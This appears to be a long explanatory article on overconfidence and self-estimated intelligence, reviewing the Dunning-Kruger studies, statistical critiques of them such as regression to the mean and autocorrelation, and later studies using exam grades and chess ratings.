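Two findings on education seem to conflict, but both could be true. Graduates in Furnham and Semmelink's study rated themselves about 6 points higher on the 100-point scale than non-graduates with the same test score, sex, age and personality. Yet the older adults with a university-level education underestimated their reasoning ability by about 5 IQ points. Suppose a graduate and a non-graduate both have an IQ of 120 and estimate theirs at 115 and 110. The graduate rates herself higher but still underestimates her intelligence. The graduates in Furnham and Semmelink's study may also have had good reason to rate themselves higher, since a degree is evidence of abilities that a test of mental speed doesn't measure.

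Zajenkowski and Gignac (2018), in *Why do angry people overestimate their intelligence?*, studied groups of 303 and 225 people and found that those who were quick to anger also rated their own intelligence higher, even after controlling for measured intelligence and neuroticism. The participants were undergraduates in Warsaw who rated their intelligence on a 25-point scale before taking a test (University of Western Australia, 2018).

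The link between anger and self-rated intelligence is easy to miss because anger-prone people also tend to be anxious, and anxious people rate themselves lower. In an earlier conference abstract, *Why angry people think they are more intelligent?*, Zajenkowski reported a correlation of only about .10 between anger and self-estimates. Once he took neuroticism into account, people one standard deviation higher in anger rated their intelligence 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher, or about three or four IQ points. The angrier participants also tended to do worse on the ability tests. Narcissism partly accounted for this link in the second group. Gignac has speculated that narcissists grow angry as they notice the gap between their self-image and their achievements, but the study can't show which came first.

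### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

Some people may be overconfident about everything, including their intelligence. Researchers disagree about this, partly because the usual measures of overconfidence also reflect ability.

Binnendyk and Pennycook tried to keep skill out of their measure of overconfidence. In their Generalized Overconfidence Task, participants see ten distorted images for a fraction of a second each. After each one, they choose between two descriptions, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. At the end, they estimate how much better than chance they did. The average score was about 5.9 out of 10, compared with 5 for guessing. People had almost no idea how well they had done, and their estimates did not rise with their scores, so anyone who reports doing well is claiming a skill without good grounds.

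When people repeated the task 15 days later with different images, their two estimates correlated at .54 in one study and .53 in another. Their scores on the two occasions were almost unrelated (.01 to .05), so skill can't explain why the same people kept giving high estimates. But two weeks is a short time, and a lasting trait should also show up on other tasks.

The researchers compared participants' estimates on the image task with how much they overestimated their scores on two ordinary tests. The first, the Cognitive Reflection Test, measures analytic thinking with questions that invite a quick wrong answer. For example, when asked what place you are in after overtaking the person in second place, many people say first, but the answer is second. Participants averaged 2.8 out of 6 on this test and thought they had got 4.4. On the second, a numeracy test, their average score and average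 guess were both 3.3. Estimates on the image task correlated at .18 with overestimation on the analytic test and .25 with overestimation on the numeracy test. These correlations are weak, like those between the tasks in Li and colleagues' study.

| Measure | Correlation with estimates on the image task |
|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | .34 |
| Finding meaningless sentences profound | .34 |
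| Overclaiming | .30 |
| Telling true headlines from false ones | −.28 |
| Dogmatism | .26 |
| Narcissism | .16 |
| Extraversion | .16 |
| Self-rated intellectual humility | −.08 (could be due to chance) |

The correlation with dogmatism suggests that people with unfounded confidence are somewhat less willing to reconsider their views. About 58 of every 100 people with above-median estimates would also be above the median for dogmatism. The near-zero result for humility is harder to explain. People may not recognise their own overconfidence, or they may admit that their opinions could be wrong while still thinking they are good at spotting chimpanzees. Some people may also have given high estimates because they misunderstood "better than chance", and they might have misunderstood it again two weeks later.

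### Why people place themselves too high

In *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) tested three explanations of overplacement: people reason correctly from limited information, they protect their self-image, or they want to impress others. Their 2010 working paper, *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, describes the experiment in detail.

The participants were 1,063 trainee truck drivers at a school in the American Midwest, tested in groups of 20 to 30. They took a numeracy test, and 1,016 of them also took a version of Raven's matrices. Before and after each test, they guessed which fifth of their group they would be in, and they earned $2 for each correct guess. Well over 60% placed themselves in the top two fifths, and very few in the bottom two.

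That pattern doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose 40 of 100 people are able and 60 are not, and their only evidence is an easy test that all the able people and half of the others pass. Seventy people pass, and 40 of them are able, so each person who passes can correctly conclude that they have a 57% chance of being able. If researchers ask for their best guess, all 70 will reasonably say they are in the top 40.

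Burks and colleagues devised a test of this explanation. If people start from the same assumptions, reason correctly and answer honestly, those who belong in a given fifth should choose it at least as often as people from any other fifth. On the numeracy test, only 18% of trainees in the middle fifth placed themselves there, compared with 27% of those in the second-lowest fifth and 40% of those in the lowest. In 100,000 simulations using the version of the theory that best fitted the data, a mismatch as large as the real one appeared only about 0.1% of the time for numeracy and 0.5% for the matrices. So at least one of the theory's assumptions is wrong, though the test can't show which.

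If the second explanation were right, people who think well of themselves would avoid finding out more, since the news could only spoil their self-image. When the researchers offered trainees their exact score and rank, those who placed themselves higher were more likely to accept. For each fifth higher they placed themselves, trainees were about 3 percentage points more likely to ask for their matrices result and almost 6 points more likely to ask for their numeracy result. This counts against the idea that people stay overconfident by avoiding feedback, though they could still protect their self-image in other ways, such as forgetting bad results or explaining them away.

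If the third explanation is right, people who want to dominate others should make the highest claims. The trainees filled in a personality questionnaire with a scale for "social potency", an inclination to take a dominant role. Of those above the median on this scale, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth on the matrices, compared with 33% of those below it. In both groups, 20% were actually in the top fifth. Wanting to be close to other people made no difference, and people who were sensitive to stress placed themselves lower.

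The 22-point gap partly reflects other traits. After adjusting for these and for test scores, trainees at the 75th percentile of social potency were only about 9 points more likely to claim a place in the top fifth than those at the 25th. The evidence for signalling is also less direct than that against the other two explanations. The researchers had promised the trainees that their employer wouldn't see their individual answers, so they had hardly anyone to impress, and exaggerating could cost them money. Perhaps dominant people exaggerate out of habit, or believe their own claims. Burks and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish lying to others from self-deception.

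The experiment also can't show whether the most able people overrate themselves. Overplacement was common at every level of ability except the top fifth, where it was impossible because there was no higher group.

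## Are the least able the most overconfident?

The studies behind the Dunning-Kruger effect found something narrower than the popular version, which holds that stupid people are sure of themselves and clever people are full of doubt. If the popular version were true, the stereotype of the arrogant clever person would be the reverse of the truth. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years over whether the effect reveals anything special about low scorers.

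### What Kruger and Dunning found

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored well if their ratings resembled those of professional comedians. Another 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, and 84 took a 20-question grammar test.

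In the last study, 140 students attempted ten card puzzles. A typical puzzle shows four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and gives a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. (The answer is A and 4.)

After each test, the students estimated their percentile, roughly the percentage of fellow students they had outscored. In the last three studies, they also guessed how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning then ranked the students by score and split them into quarters.

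| Test and group | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual number right | Estimated number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, lowest quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Logic, highest quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 of 20 | 14.0 |
| Grammar, lowest quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Grammar, highest quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 of 20 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles, lowest quarter | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |
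| Card puzzles, highest quarter | 90 | 79 | 10 of 10 | just under 9 |

The joke ratings gave a similar result. The lowest quarter were at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 58th.

Kruger and Dunning found that students' opinions of themselves differed much less than their scores did. On every test, low scorers still gave themselves a lower percentile than high scorers gave themselves. Low scorers rated themselves higher only when guessing how many logic questions they had got right. The lowest quarter guessed 14.2 on average and the highest 14.0, but those groups had only 11 and 13 students. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) point out in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* that somebody made up the well-known online graph in which confidence peaks at "Mount Stupid" among people who know almost nothing.

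The popular version also confuses being bad at something with being unintelligent. Kruger and Dunning compared students with their peers on one skill at a time, and Cornell students who scored in the bottom quarter on grammar may be excellent at physics. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, quotes Dunning as saying that "the effect is about us, not them".

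### The double burden

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that unskilled people make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to notice them. For example, a student needs to know the same rules to recognize an ungrammatical sentence as to write a correct one. Since people usually give the answer that seems best to them, a student who can't see her errors will assume she did well.

Kruger and Dunning limit their theory to skills that consist mainly of knowledge. Golf is different, because a player doesn't need a good swing to know that a shot went wrong. They also limit it to people who know enough to come up with an answer, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

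To test the theory, Kruger and Dunning asked the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters, some weeks after the grammar test, to mark five other students' papers. The high scorers' marks correlated at .66 with the true scores and the low scorers' marks at .37. After seeing how weak the other papers were, the high scorers raised their estimates of their own percentile, which suggests they had placed themselves too low because they assumed everyone else had done well too. The low scorers did not lower theirs. But the low scorers could hardly have marked as well as the high scorers, because someone who marks a multiple-choice test without an answer key has to rely on their own answers, and these students had got more than half of theirs wrong.

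The training experiment is stronger evidence. After the card puzzles, 70 of the 140 students, chosen at random, spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then looked through their own answers and estimated their results again. Trained low scorers lowered their estimate from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, and their estimated percentile from the 51st to the 32nd. Untrained low scorers raised their estimate from 5.8 right answers to 6.3.

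So people who learn how to solve a puzzle can see that they got it wrong before, and no statistical artifact explains that change. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between low and high scorers came from missing knowledge. Card puzzles also suit the theory unusually well, because students who averaged 0.3 out of 10 were probably using the same wrong method every time. Learning the right one therefore exposed nearly all their mistakes.

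Kruger and Dunning also reported that students who were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones overestimated themselves more, even after allowing for their scores. But for the weakest students, misjudging answers and overestimating the score are almost the same thing. If a student has no right answers but believes six of her ten are right, she has misjudged six answers and overestimated her score by six. Untrained students in the lowest quarter thought they had solved 6.3 problems and correctly judged whether 3.5 of their answers were right or wrong, close to the 3.7 expected if all ten answers were wrong.

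### The statistical objection

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, Krueger (not the Kruger of the original paper) and Mueller (2002) repeated the research and found no sign that differences in self-insight caused the errors. They offered a simpler explanation, arguing that two ordinary tendencies would produce the same pattern. Later critics added a third tendency.

The first is regression to the mean. McIntosh and Della Sala illustrate it with height and weight. Tall people tend to be heavier, but the 25 shortest people in a group of 100 won't all be among the 25 lightest. On average, the shortest people will rank higher for weight than for height, and the tallest will rank lower. This happens whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated. Test scores and self-estimates are imperfectly correlated too, so the lowest scorers will, on average, rank higher for self-estimates than for scores.

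Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They replied that regression should make high scorers as wrong as low scorers, whereas their low scorers' estimates were off by nearly four times as much. The second tendency, for most people to rate themselves above average, accounts for that difference. The students in the four studies placed themselves, on average, between the 61st and 71st percentiles. Self-estimates drift towards this inflated average instead of the 50th percentile, which makes low scorers' estimates less accurate and high scorers' more accurate.

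The third factor is the limits of the scale. A student at the 5th percentile can underestimate herself by at most 5 points but overestimate herself by more than 90, so even random errors push her average guess up. High scorers face the opposite limit, and on the card puzzles everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how large an effect the first two tendencies can have by themselves. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve, and both scores and self-estimates are measured in standard deviations from the average score. Each person's self-estimate is 0.3 times their score, plus 0.4, plus a random error. The errors are typically as large for low scorers as for high scorers, and they make the self-estimates as spread out overall as the scores.

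Both numbers in the example are realistic. Scores and self-estimates correlate at .3, and *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, found a similar average correlation of .32. Adding 0.4 puts the average person's self-estimate at the 66th percentile, close to the average in Kruger and Dunning's studies.

| Group, sorted by score | Average score | Average self-estimate | Error |
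|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −1.27 (10th percentile) | 0.02 (51st percentile) | +1.29 |
| Highest quarter | +1.27 (90th percentile) | 0.78 (78th percentile) | −0.49 |

The lowest quarter's self-estimate is 0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.4 = 0.02, and the highest quarter's is 0.3 × 1.27 + 0.4 = 0.78. Low scorers think they are about average and overestimate themselves by 1.29, while high scorers underestimate themselves by 0.49. This difference appears even though everyone in the example judges themselves by the same rule and has the same self-insight.

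The example also comes close to the real figures. Researchers usually record each person's estimate as a percentile and average the percentiles. If we do the same here, the lowest quarter overestimate themselves by 38 percentile points and the highest quarter underestimate themselves by 16. The meta-analysis found gaps of 37 and 20 points.

Without the 0.4, both groups would be wrong by 0.89, in opposite directions. If scores and self-estimates correlated perfectly but the 0.4 remained, everyone would overestimate themselves by 0.4. Either change makes the lopsided pattern disappear, as it did in Krueger and Mueller's real data when they statistically removed either tendency.

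The objection also applies to the high scorers. Writers often cite their low guesses as evidence that able people are modest, but the example produces those guesses without any modesty. The Dunning-Kruger graph therefore can't refute the stereotype that clever people are arrogant.

### Sorting by confidence instead

Now take the same imaginary people and sort them by how highly they rate themselves.

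| Group, sorted by self-estimate | Average self-estimate | Average score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident quarter | −0.87 (19th percentile) | −0.38 (35th percentile) | −0.49 |
| Most confident quarter | +1.67 (95th percentile) | +0.38 (65th percentile) | +1.29 |

In this table, the people who overestimate themselves most are above average in ability. Although both tables describe the same people, this one could be used to argue that clever people are conceited, and the earlier one that incompetent people are.

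Neither table is enough to answer the question, because overestimation is a self-estimate minus a score. Selecting people with low scores makes that difference larger, and so does selecting people with high self-estimates. Both groups will tend to overestimate themselves as long as the correlation between self-estimates and scores is, for whatever reason, well short of perfect.

The averages would also look much the same if low scorers had less insight. If their guesses were more erratic than other people's, with some much too high and others much too low, the extra errors would cancel out in the group's average, apart from the effect of the scale's limits. To detect them, researchers have to measure how widely individual guesses vary, or how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

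The first table is useful to a teacher who wants to know how wrong students who failed an exam are likely to be about their results. The second is useful to an employer interviewing a very confident candidate.

### When the test is hard

Which people misjudge themselves most may depend on how hard the test seems. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006 with trivia quizzes and word games designed to seem easy or hard. According to *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), people of every level thought they had beaten most of the others on the easy tasks, so the best performers were roughly right and the worst were far too confident. On the hard tasks, everyone thought they had done badly compared with others, so the worst performers looked accurate and the best greatly underestimated themselves.

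This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people place themselves too low on hard quizzes. It also follows from the worked example if we subtract 0.4 instead of adding it. The lowest quarter then put themselves at the 22nd percentile, not far above their true position, while the highest quarter put themselves at the 49th. By Kruger and Dunning's reasoning, the most skilled people would now be the ones who lacked insight.

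Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, replied that the original tests weren't easy. Students got 49% of the card puzzles and 66% of the grammar questions right on average. But Burson and colleagues' argument is about how hard a test seems. The card puzzles evidently seemed manageable, since students thought they had solved 6.6 of the ten on average when they had solved 4.9.

Ehrlinger and colleagues' other reply is better. They argued that people have little idea how they or anyone else will do at trivia and word games because these tasks are unfamiliar. They turned to university exams and debating tournaments, where people have had plenty of practice and feedback, and found that poor performers still lacked insight into how badly they had done. Offering rewards for accuracy didn't solve the problem either, so it's unlikely that low scorers know the truth and just don't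 want to admit it. These findings don't rule out regression, which will occur in any setting, with or without rewards, unless people's estimates track their results almost perfectly.

### Random numbers and "autocorrelation"

Some critics have even produced the pattern from random numbers, with no data from people. *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (2016), by Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues, used such numbers to study the graphs that researchers draw of self-assessment. If each imaginary student gets a random score from 0 to 100 and an unrelated random self-estimate from 0 to 100, the lowest-scoring quarter will score 12.5 on average and the highest 87.5, but both will have an average self-estimate of about 50. On a graph, the lines for scores and self-estimates cross in an X.

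In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017) also studied 1,154 real people, from first-year undergraduates to professors. Participants rated their ability to answer each of 25 questions about scientific reasoning and then took the test. The familiar pattern appeared when the researchers sorted participants by score, but almost vanished when they grouped them by academic rank. Students in their first two years overestimated their scores by 2.1 percentage points on average, while professors underestimated theirs by 2.4, though the professors' estimates clustered more tightly around their actual scores. Only 5.3% of all participants overestimated themselves by more than 30 points.

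Grouping by academic rank avoids using the test score twice, but academic rank is a rough guide to skill. About 11% of the newer students scored in the top quarter, so an average that includes them could hide a good deal of overconfidence among the weakest. The participants also barely overrated themselves overall, with an average self-rating of 74.8% and an average score of 73.6%, perhaps because the researchers asked about particular questions and not about how participants compared with others. Even in Kruger and Dunning's logic study, students' average guess of their number of right answers was almost exactly right (13.3 against 12.9), although they placed themselves well above average.

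*Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026) compared 11,229 real test results with the same number of simulated results from random guessing. It concluded that at least 90% of participants took the test seriously and judged themselves reasonably well, and that people who answered at random could account for nearly all the gross overestimates. Someone who clicks through a test without reading it will get a low score, and their self-rating may mean nothing. This is a useful warning about unpaid online tests, but the comparison doesn't show that guessers actually produced the overestimates.

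In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix drew the most sweeping conclusion, that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology". If *x* is the test score and *y* is the self-estimate, the Dunning-Kruger graph leads readers to compare the error, *y* − *x*, with *x*. Since *x* is part of both, the two will tend to be correlated even if *x* and *y* are random. If *x* and *y* are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation is −.71.

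The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion goes too far. If self-estimates are random, people have no idea how good they are, and the low scorers really do overestimate themselves. If people knew their own scores, *y* would equal *x*, the error would always be zero and the graph would show no pattern, even though *x* would still be on both sides. So the pattern depends on the fact that people's self-estimates follow their scores only loosely.

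A post in IASE's *Statisticians React to the News* similarly argues that even if regression explains the whole effect, it is still worth knowing that people with low ability overestimate themselves. But the simulations show that the graph isn't evidence of a difference in self-insight between low and high scorers, because it looks much the same when everyone is equally bad at judging their own ability.

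Like Fix, the McGill article wrongly argues that a real psychological effect can't be reproduced with random noise. It also repeats the false claim that regression to the mean occurs only when researchers measure the same thing repeatedly. It also occurs between different measures, such as height and weight.

### Dunning's reply

Dunning (2022) replied to McIntosh and Della Sala's article in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*. Both pieces appeared in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. He objected that they had ignored research designed to deal with the problem. For example, Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead of by the exam whose result the students were predicting, and the effect shrank but remained. It also remained when Dunning and others corrected for random error in the tests.

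These corrections remove only part of the regression. Suppose the test in the worked example has a reliability of .8, where 1 would mean no random error. Correcting for this raises the correlation between ability and self-estimate from .30 to about .34, and lowers the bottom quarter's self-estimate only from the 51st percentile to the 49th. More generally, McIntosh and Della Sala pointed out in their rejoinder, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), that the shortest people will rank higher for weight than for height even though we can measure both almost perfectly.

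Dunning also cited evidence that doesn't use the disputed graph. Of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed, but only three of them realised it before they watched a video of themselves. But if nearly everyone expects to pass, nearly everyone who fails will be wrong, whether or not they have less insight than the students who passed. After the video, 17 recognised that they had failed, so some of the students knew enough to spot a failure but hadn't had a clear view of their own performance. The 19 who still didn't recognise it fit Dunning's theory better.

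His most direct evidence for the double burden came from Jansen and colleagues, who tested over 3,500 people in each of two studies. Their answers best fitted a statistical model in which poor performers were worse at judging whether an answer was right. McIntosh and Della Sala accepted that this was promising but noted that the assumption added little. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quartile, the predictions with and without it were indistinguishable.

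Part of the quarrel is about words. Dunning sometimes uses "the Dunning-Kruger effect" to mean the theory that lack of skill hides itself, and sometimes to mean the pattern of errors. McIntosh and Della Sala never denied the pattern, and he is right that it matters whatever its cause. He mentions a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average. Such students may not seek help they need. (Those who got an A had expected a B+, so here too the weaker students expected less than the stronger ones.)

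The two sides agree that a false belief can cause both a mistake and confidence in it. For example, some people confidently say that £100 will be worth £200 after 20 years at 5% compound interest, because they add £5 a year and don't realise that the interest earns interest. The right answer is £265. People with no method at all are more likely to know that they don't know. A wrong method may also have caused both the mistakes and the confidence in Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles. An intelligent person who has learned the wrong rule can be overconfident in the same way.

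McIntosh and Della Sala also expect that the poorest performers will often be the worst at telling their successes from their failures, but they point out that this wouldn't make them overconfident. Separating the two requires studies designed to remove the artefact. Researchers including Feld and colleagues and, in 2026, Dawson and de Meza have attempted this.

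## What do tests that allow for chance show about ability and overconfidence?

Suppose two equally skilled students both expect to get 7 out of 10 in an exam. One meets unfamiliar questions and gets 5, while the other is lucky and gets 8. The first looks weak and overconfident, and the second looks strong and underconfident. Researchers have tried several ways of removing this effect of chance. Most still find that less able people overestimate themselves more, though the difference is smaller than in the raw scores. The evidence that they have less insight is mixed, and one team argues that abler people are more overconfident.

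### A second measure of ability

One way to allow for chance is to measure ability twice. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their exam grades four weeks in advance. Grades ran from 0 to 10, and students whose predictions came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for €20 vouchers. The 67 students with complete records expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45.

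Feld and colleagues treat an exam grade as skill plus luck. A student's overestimation is her prediction minus her grade, so it equals her real overconfidence minus her luck. Good luck raises the grade and lowers the overestimation, so the two look negatively related even if skill and real overconfidence are unrelated. In that case, if luck accounts for half the variance (a measure of spread) in grades, overestimation will appear to fall by half a point for every extra grade point.

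To get round this, they used each student's first-year average grade, which typically covered eight courses finished at least eight months earlier. Luck in those courses shouldn't affect luck in the new exam. They predicted each student's exam grade from this average. An average of 7, for example, predicted about 6.4. They then compared overestimation with the predicted grade instead of the real one.

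With the real grades, overestimation fell by 0.77 points for each extra grade point. With the predicted grades it fell by 0.60. On these figures, a student at the 10th percentile of skill expected about 1.8 points too many, and a student at the 90th expected 0.2 too few. (The paper prints 1.41 for the weaker student, but the line it fitted to the data gives 1.80.)

Feld and colleagues also explain why earlier corrections disagreed. Krueger and Mueller had used a second test too, but scores on the two versions correlated at only .56 for the easy test and .17 for the hard one, and that much noise in the second test can hide a real effect. Ehrlinger and colleagues, who did find the effect, adjusted for the test's reliability but used the same score to measure both skill and overestimation. According to Feld and colleagues, that adjustment makes the bias worse.

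The Maastricht study is small and covers one course. Lucky first-year grades might also have made some students more confident, but that would make the estimated effect too small.

Because overestimation fell by 0.60 points for each extra point of skill, students' expectations rose by only 0.40. Abler students expected better grades, but their expectations differed from those of weaker students by less than their skill did. Poor insight among the weaker students could explain this, but so could ordinary caution. A student who isn't sure how good she is will sensibly guess close to the class average, which is too high if she is weak and too low if she is strong.

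### Are weaker people's guesses more erratic?

In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two other tests to separate poor insight from ordinary caution. Both start with the straight line that best predicts people's self-estimates from their IQ scores. The first test measures how far each person's self-estimate is from the line, in either direction. If less intelligent people have less insight, their self-estimates should be further from it. The second test checks whether a curve fits better than the line. If people with low IQ scores have little idea how able they are, their self-estimates will barely rise with IQ, and the curve will get steeper at higher scores.

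Among 929 people, the correlation between IQ and distance from the line was −.05, and a straight line fitted as well as a curve. People with low scores may still have overestimated themselves. In the worked example in the previous section, everyone follows the same straight-line rule, yet the lowest quarter overestimate themselves by more than a standard deviation. Gignac and Zajenkowski's result is compatible with that of Feld and colleagues, because less able people can overestimate themselves more on average without their estimates being more scattered around the line.

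In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, the philosopher Avram Hiller (2023) suspects that the result came from how the researchers converted people's answers. Participants compared their intelligence with other people's by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers turned into IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Someone who marked box 20 got a self-estimated IQ of 135, higher than about 99% of people. Hiller thinks such a person probably meant that they were cleverer than about 80% of people, an IQ of about 112. Similarly, box 10 became an IQ of 85, when the person may have meant about 95. If Hiller is right, the conversion made low scorers' overestimates look too small and high scorers' too large, which could have hidden a real difference in accuracy.

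Hiller did not rerun the analysis and accepts that nobody has checked what participants meant by their answers. A later study, *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by showing 281 people a graph of how IQ varies in the population and asking them to place themselves on a scale from 55 to 145. The participants then took verbal, numerical and spatial tests.

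| Ability | Correlation between IQ and size of error |
|---|---|
| General | −.06 |
| Verbal | −.17 |
| Numerical | .04 |
| Spatial | .03 |

The only result clearly beyond chance is that people with lower verbal ability judged that ability somewhat less accurately. The test for a curve did not firmly support the Dunning-Kruger effect for any of the four abilities, and an apparent curve for numerical ability came from a single participant. Yet when Hofer and colleagues sorted the same people into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done, they found the Dunning-Kruger pattern for general, verbal and spatial ability.

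However, this was a poor sample for studying low ability, because most participants were university students and the average IQ was about 109. Participants also estimated their general IQ at 109 on average, so they were generally right to think they were cleverer than most people. But they underestimated their numerical ability by about 10 points. Hofer and colleagues suspect that many were thinking of harder mathematics than the number series on the test.

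Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used a much broader sample, from a nationally representative study of people born in Britain. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so luck on any one test mattered little. They measured self-assessed ability by what participants said at 10 and 16 about their school performance and how clever they were. When they repeated Gignac and Zajenkowski's analysis, they did find the effect, because self-assessments followed ability more closely among more able people. Men tended to overestimate themselves and women to underestimate themselves, but the effect was not specific to either gender.

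Hiller's objection may apply here too. "Clever" has no natural unit, so the shape of the line depends partly on how researchers turn answers into numbers. Children also compare themselves with their classmates, and a bright child at a selective school might reasonably call herself average. Researchers at Clearer Thinking found support for the effect when they applied both tests to their own data. Gignac and Zajenkowski's tests haven't settled the question, but they have shown that the usual graph can appear even when the data show little of the difference in insight that people take it to prove.

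### Judging one answer at a time

Another approach is to model how people estimate their own scores, as Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) do in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. In their model, people start with an expectation of how good they are, then revise it according to which of their answers seem right. A weak performer may overestimate herself because her initial expectation was too high, because she can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, or both.

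Two hypothetical students, Ana and Ben, each get 5 of 20 questions right. Ana correctly judges whether an answer is right 90% of the time, so about 6 of her answers will seem right to her (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15). Ben judges correctly only 60% of the time, so about 9 of his will seem right to him (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15). If Ben knows his impressions are unreliable, it is sensible for him to rely more on the score he expected before the test. If he expected 13, his final estimate will be far too high even though he reasoned well from the evidence he had.

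Jansen and colleagues repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic studies on a much larger scale and compared two versions of this model. One assumed that everyone was equally good at judging their answers, while the other allowed this ability to vary with performance. The second fitted better, which is why Dunning cited the study as evidence that low performers are worse at recognising their mistakes. But according to Hofer and colleagues, Jansen's team warned against assuming that the same is true of skills other than grammar and logic.

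It may well not be true of intelligence in general. A person needs to know grammar to spot a grammatical mistake, but even someone without a high IQ can learn how clever they are from school marks or from how quickly their friends solve the same puzzle. This could explain why Jansen and colleagues found a difference in insight while Hofer and colleagues found none for general intelligence, though neither team tested the explanation.

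### Chess players who know their ratings

Tournament chess players get clearer feedback on their ability than almost anyone else. After each event, an organisation updates their public Elo rating, which is based on their results and their opponents' strength. The rating reflects many games, so one lucky win has little effect on it.

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players put their true ability an average of 89 points above their ratings. Under the Elo formula, that amounts to claiming they would score about 63% against opponents with the same rating. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering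 Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

Some of the overconfident players could have been right, since a rating can lag behind a player who is improving quickly. But a year later, only 11.3% of them had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. Others may have improved part of the way, so this doesn't prove that the rest were entirely wrong.

The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were about right on average. Luck can explain much less of this pattern than in a study based on one exam. The low ratings of beginners or fast-improving children may still be less reliable, but the year of later results makes this unlikely to explain most of the gap.

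Years of feedback had not eliminated overconfidence. It is harder to tell whether feedback had reduced it, because Heck and colleagues had no comparison group of experienced players without ratings. The top players may have learned from their results to judge themselves accurately, or people who judge themselves accurately may notice their weaknesses, work on them and become top players.

In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, a news article about the study, Dunning gives his usual explanation, that people who lack a skill have trouble seeing that they lack it. This fits chess less well than grammar, because a weak player can read her rating without understanding a position. But she might still think she lost through carelessness and not see how much her opponent understood, so she could sincerely believe her rating was unfair.

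An earlier study by Daniel Simons, one of the chess researchers, suggests that people can know they are weak and still be too optimistic. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), weaker players knew how their skill compared with others' but still predicted better results than they got, even after feedback. *Overconfidence in tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2010) found that chess players overestimated their tournament results, though their forecasts were better than random guesses and stronger players forecast more accurately. Poker players, whose results depend more on luck, also overestimated their results, and their forecasts were no better than random guesses.

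Weak performers may also be less willing to act on feedback. Dunning gave an example in an October 2025 talk, printed in Patton and Dunning's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026). His team tested business students' emotional intelligence, told them their results and offered them a book on improving it at half price. Of the top quarter, 64% wanted the book, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. Dunning attributes this to ego, but students already interested in the subject may both score higher and want to read about it.

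### Are abler people the more overconfident?

Chris Dawson and David de Meza think the Dunning-Kruger effect is the wrong way round. *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026) reanalyses a recent replication, with several thousand participants, of the 1999 experiments. High-ability people tend to be the most overconfident, according to an announcement of the work by the University of Bath, where Dawson works.

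Luck affects test scores, which makes overconfidence harder to measure. Dawson and de Meza explain in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* that researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people by their predicted scores instead of their actual scores. Nobody can foresee their luck, so a group of people who all predict 15 out of 20 should have about as much good luck as bad. If they average 13, they were overconfident by 2 points on average.

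But chance affects predictions too, since someone may misread the question or pick a round number. Choosing people for their high predictions therefore makes them look more overconfident, as the sorting example in the previous section showed. So besides regrouping people, Dawson and de Meza used a method that they say treated the randomness in scores and predictions "equally". They found that people with high expectations both performed better and overestimated themselves more.

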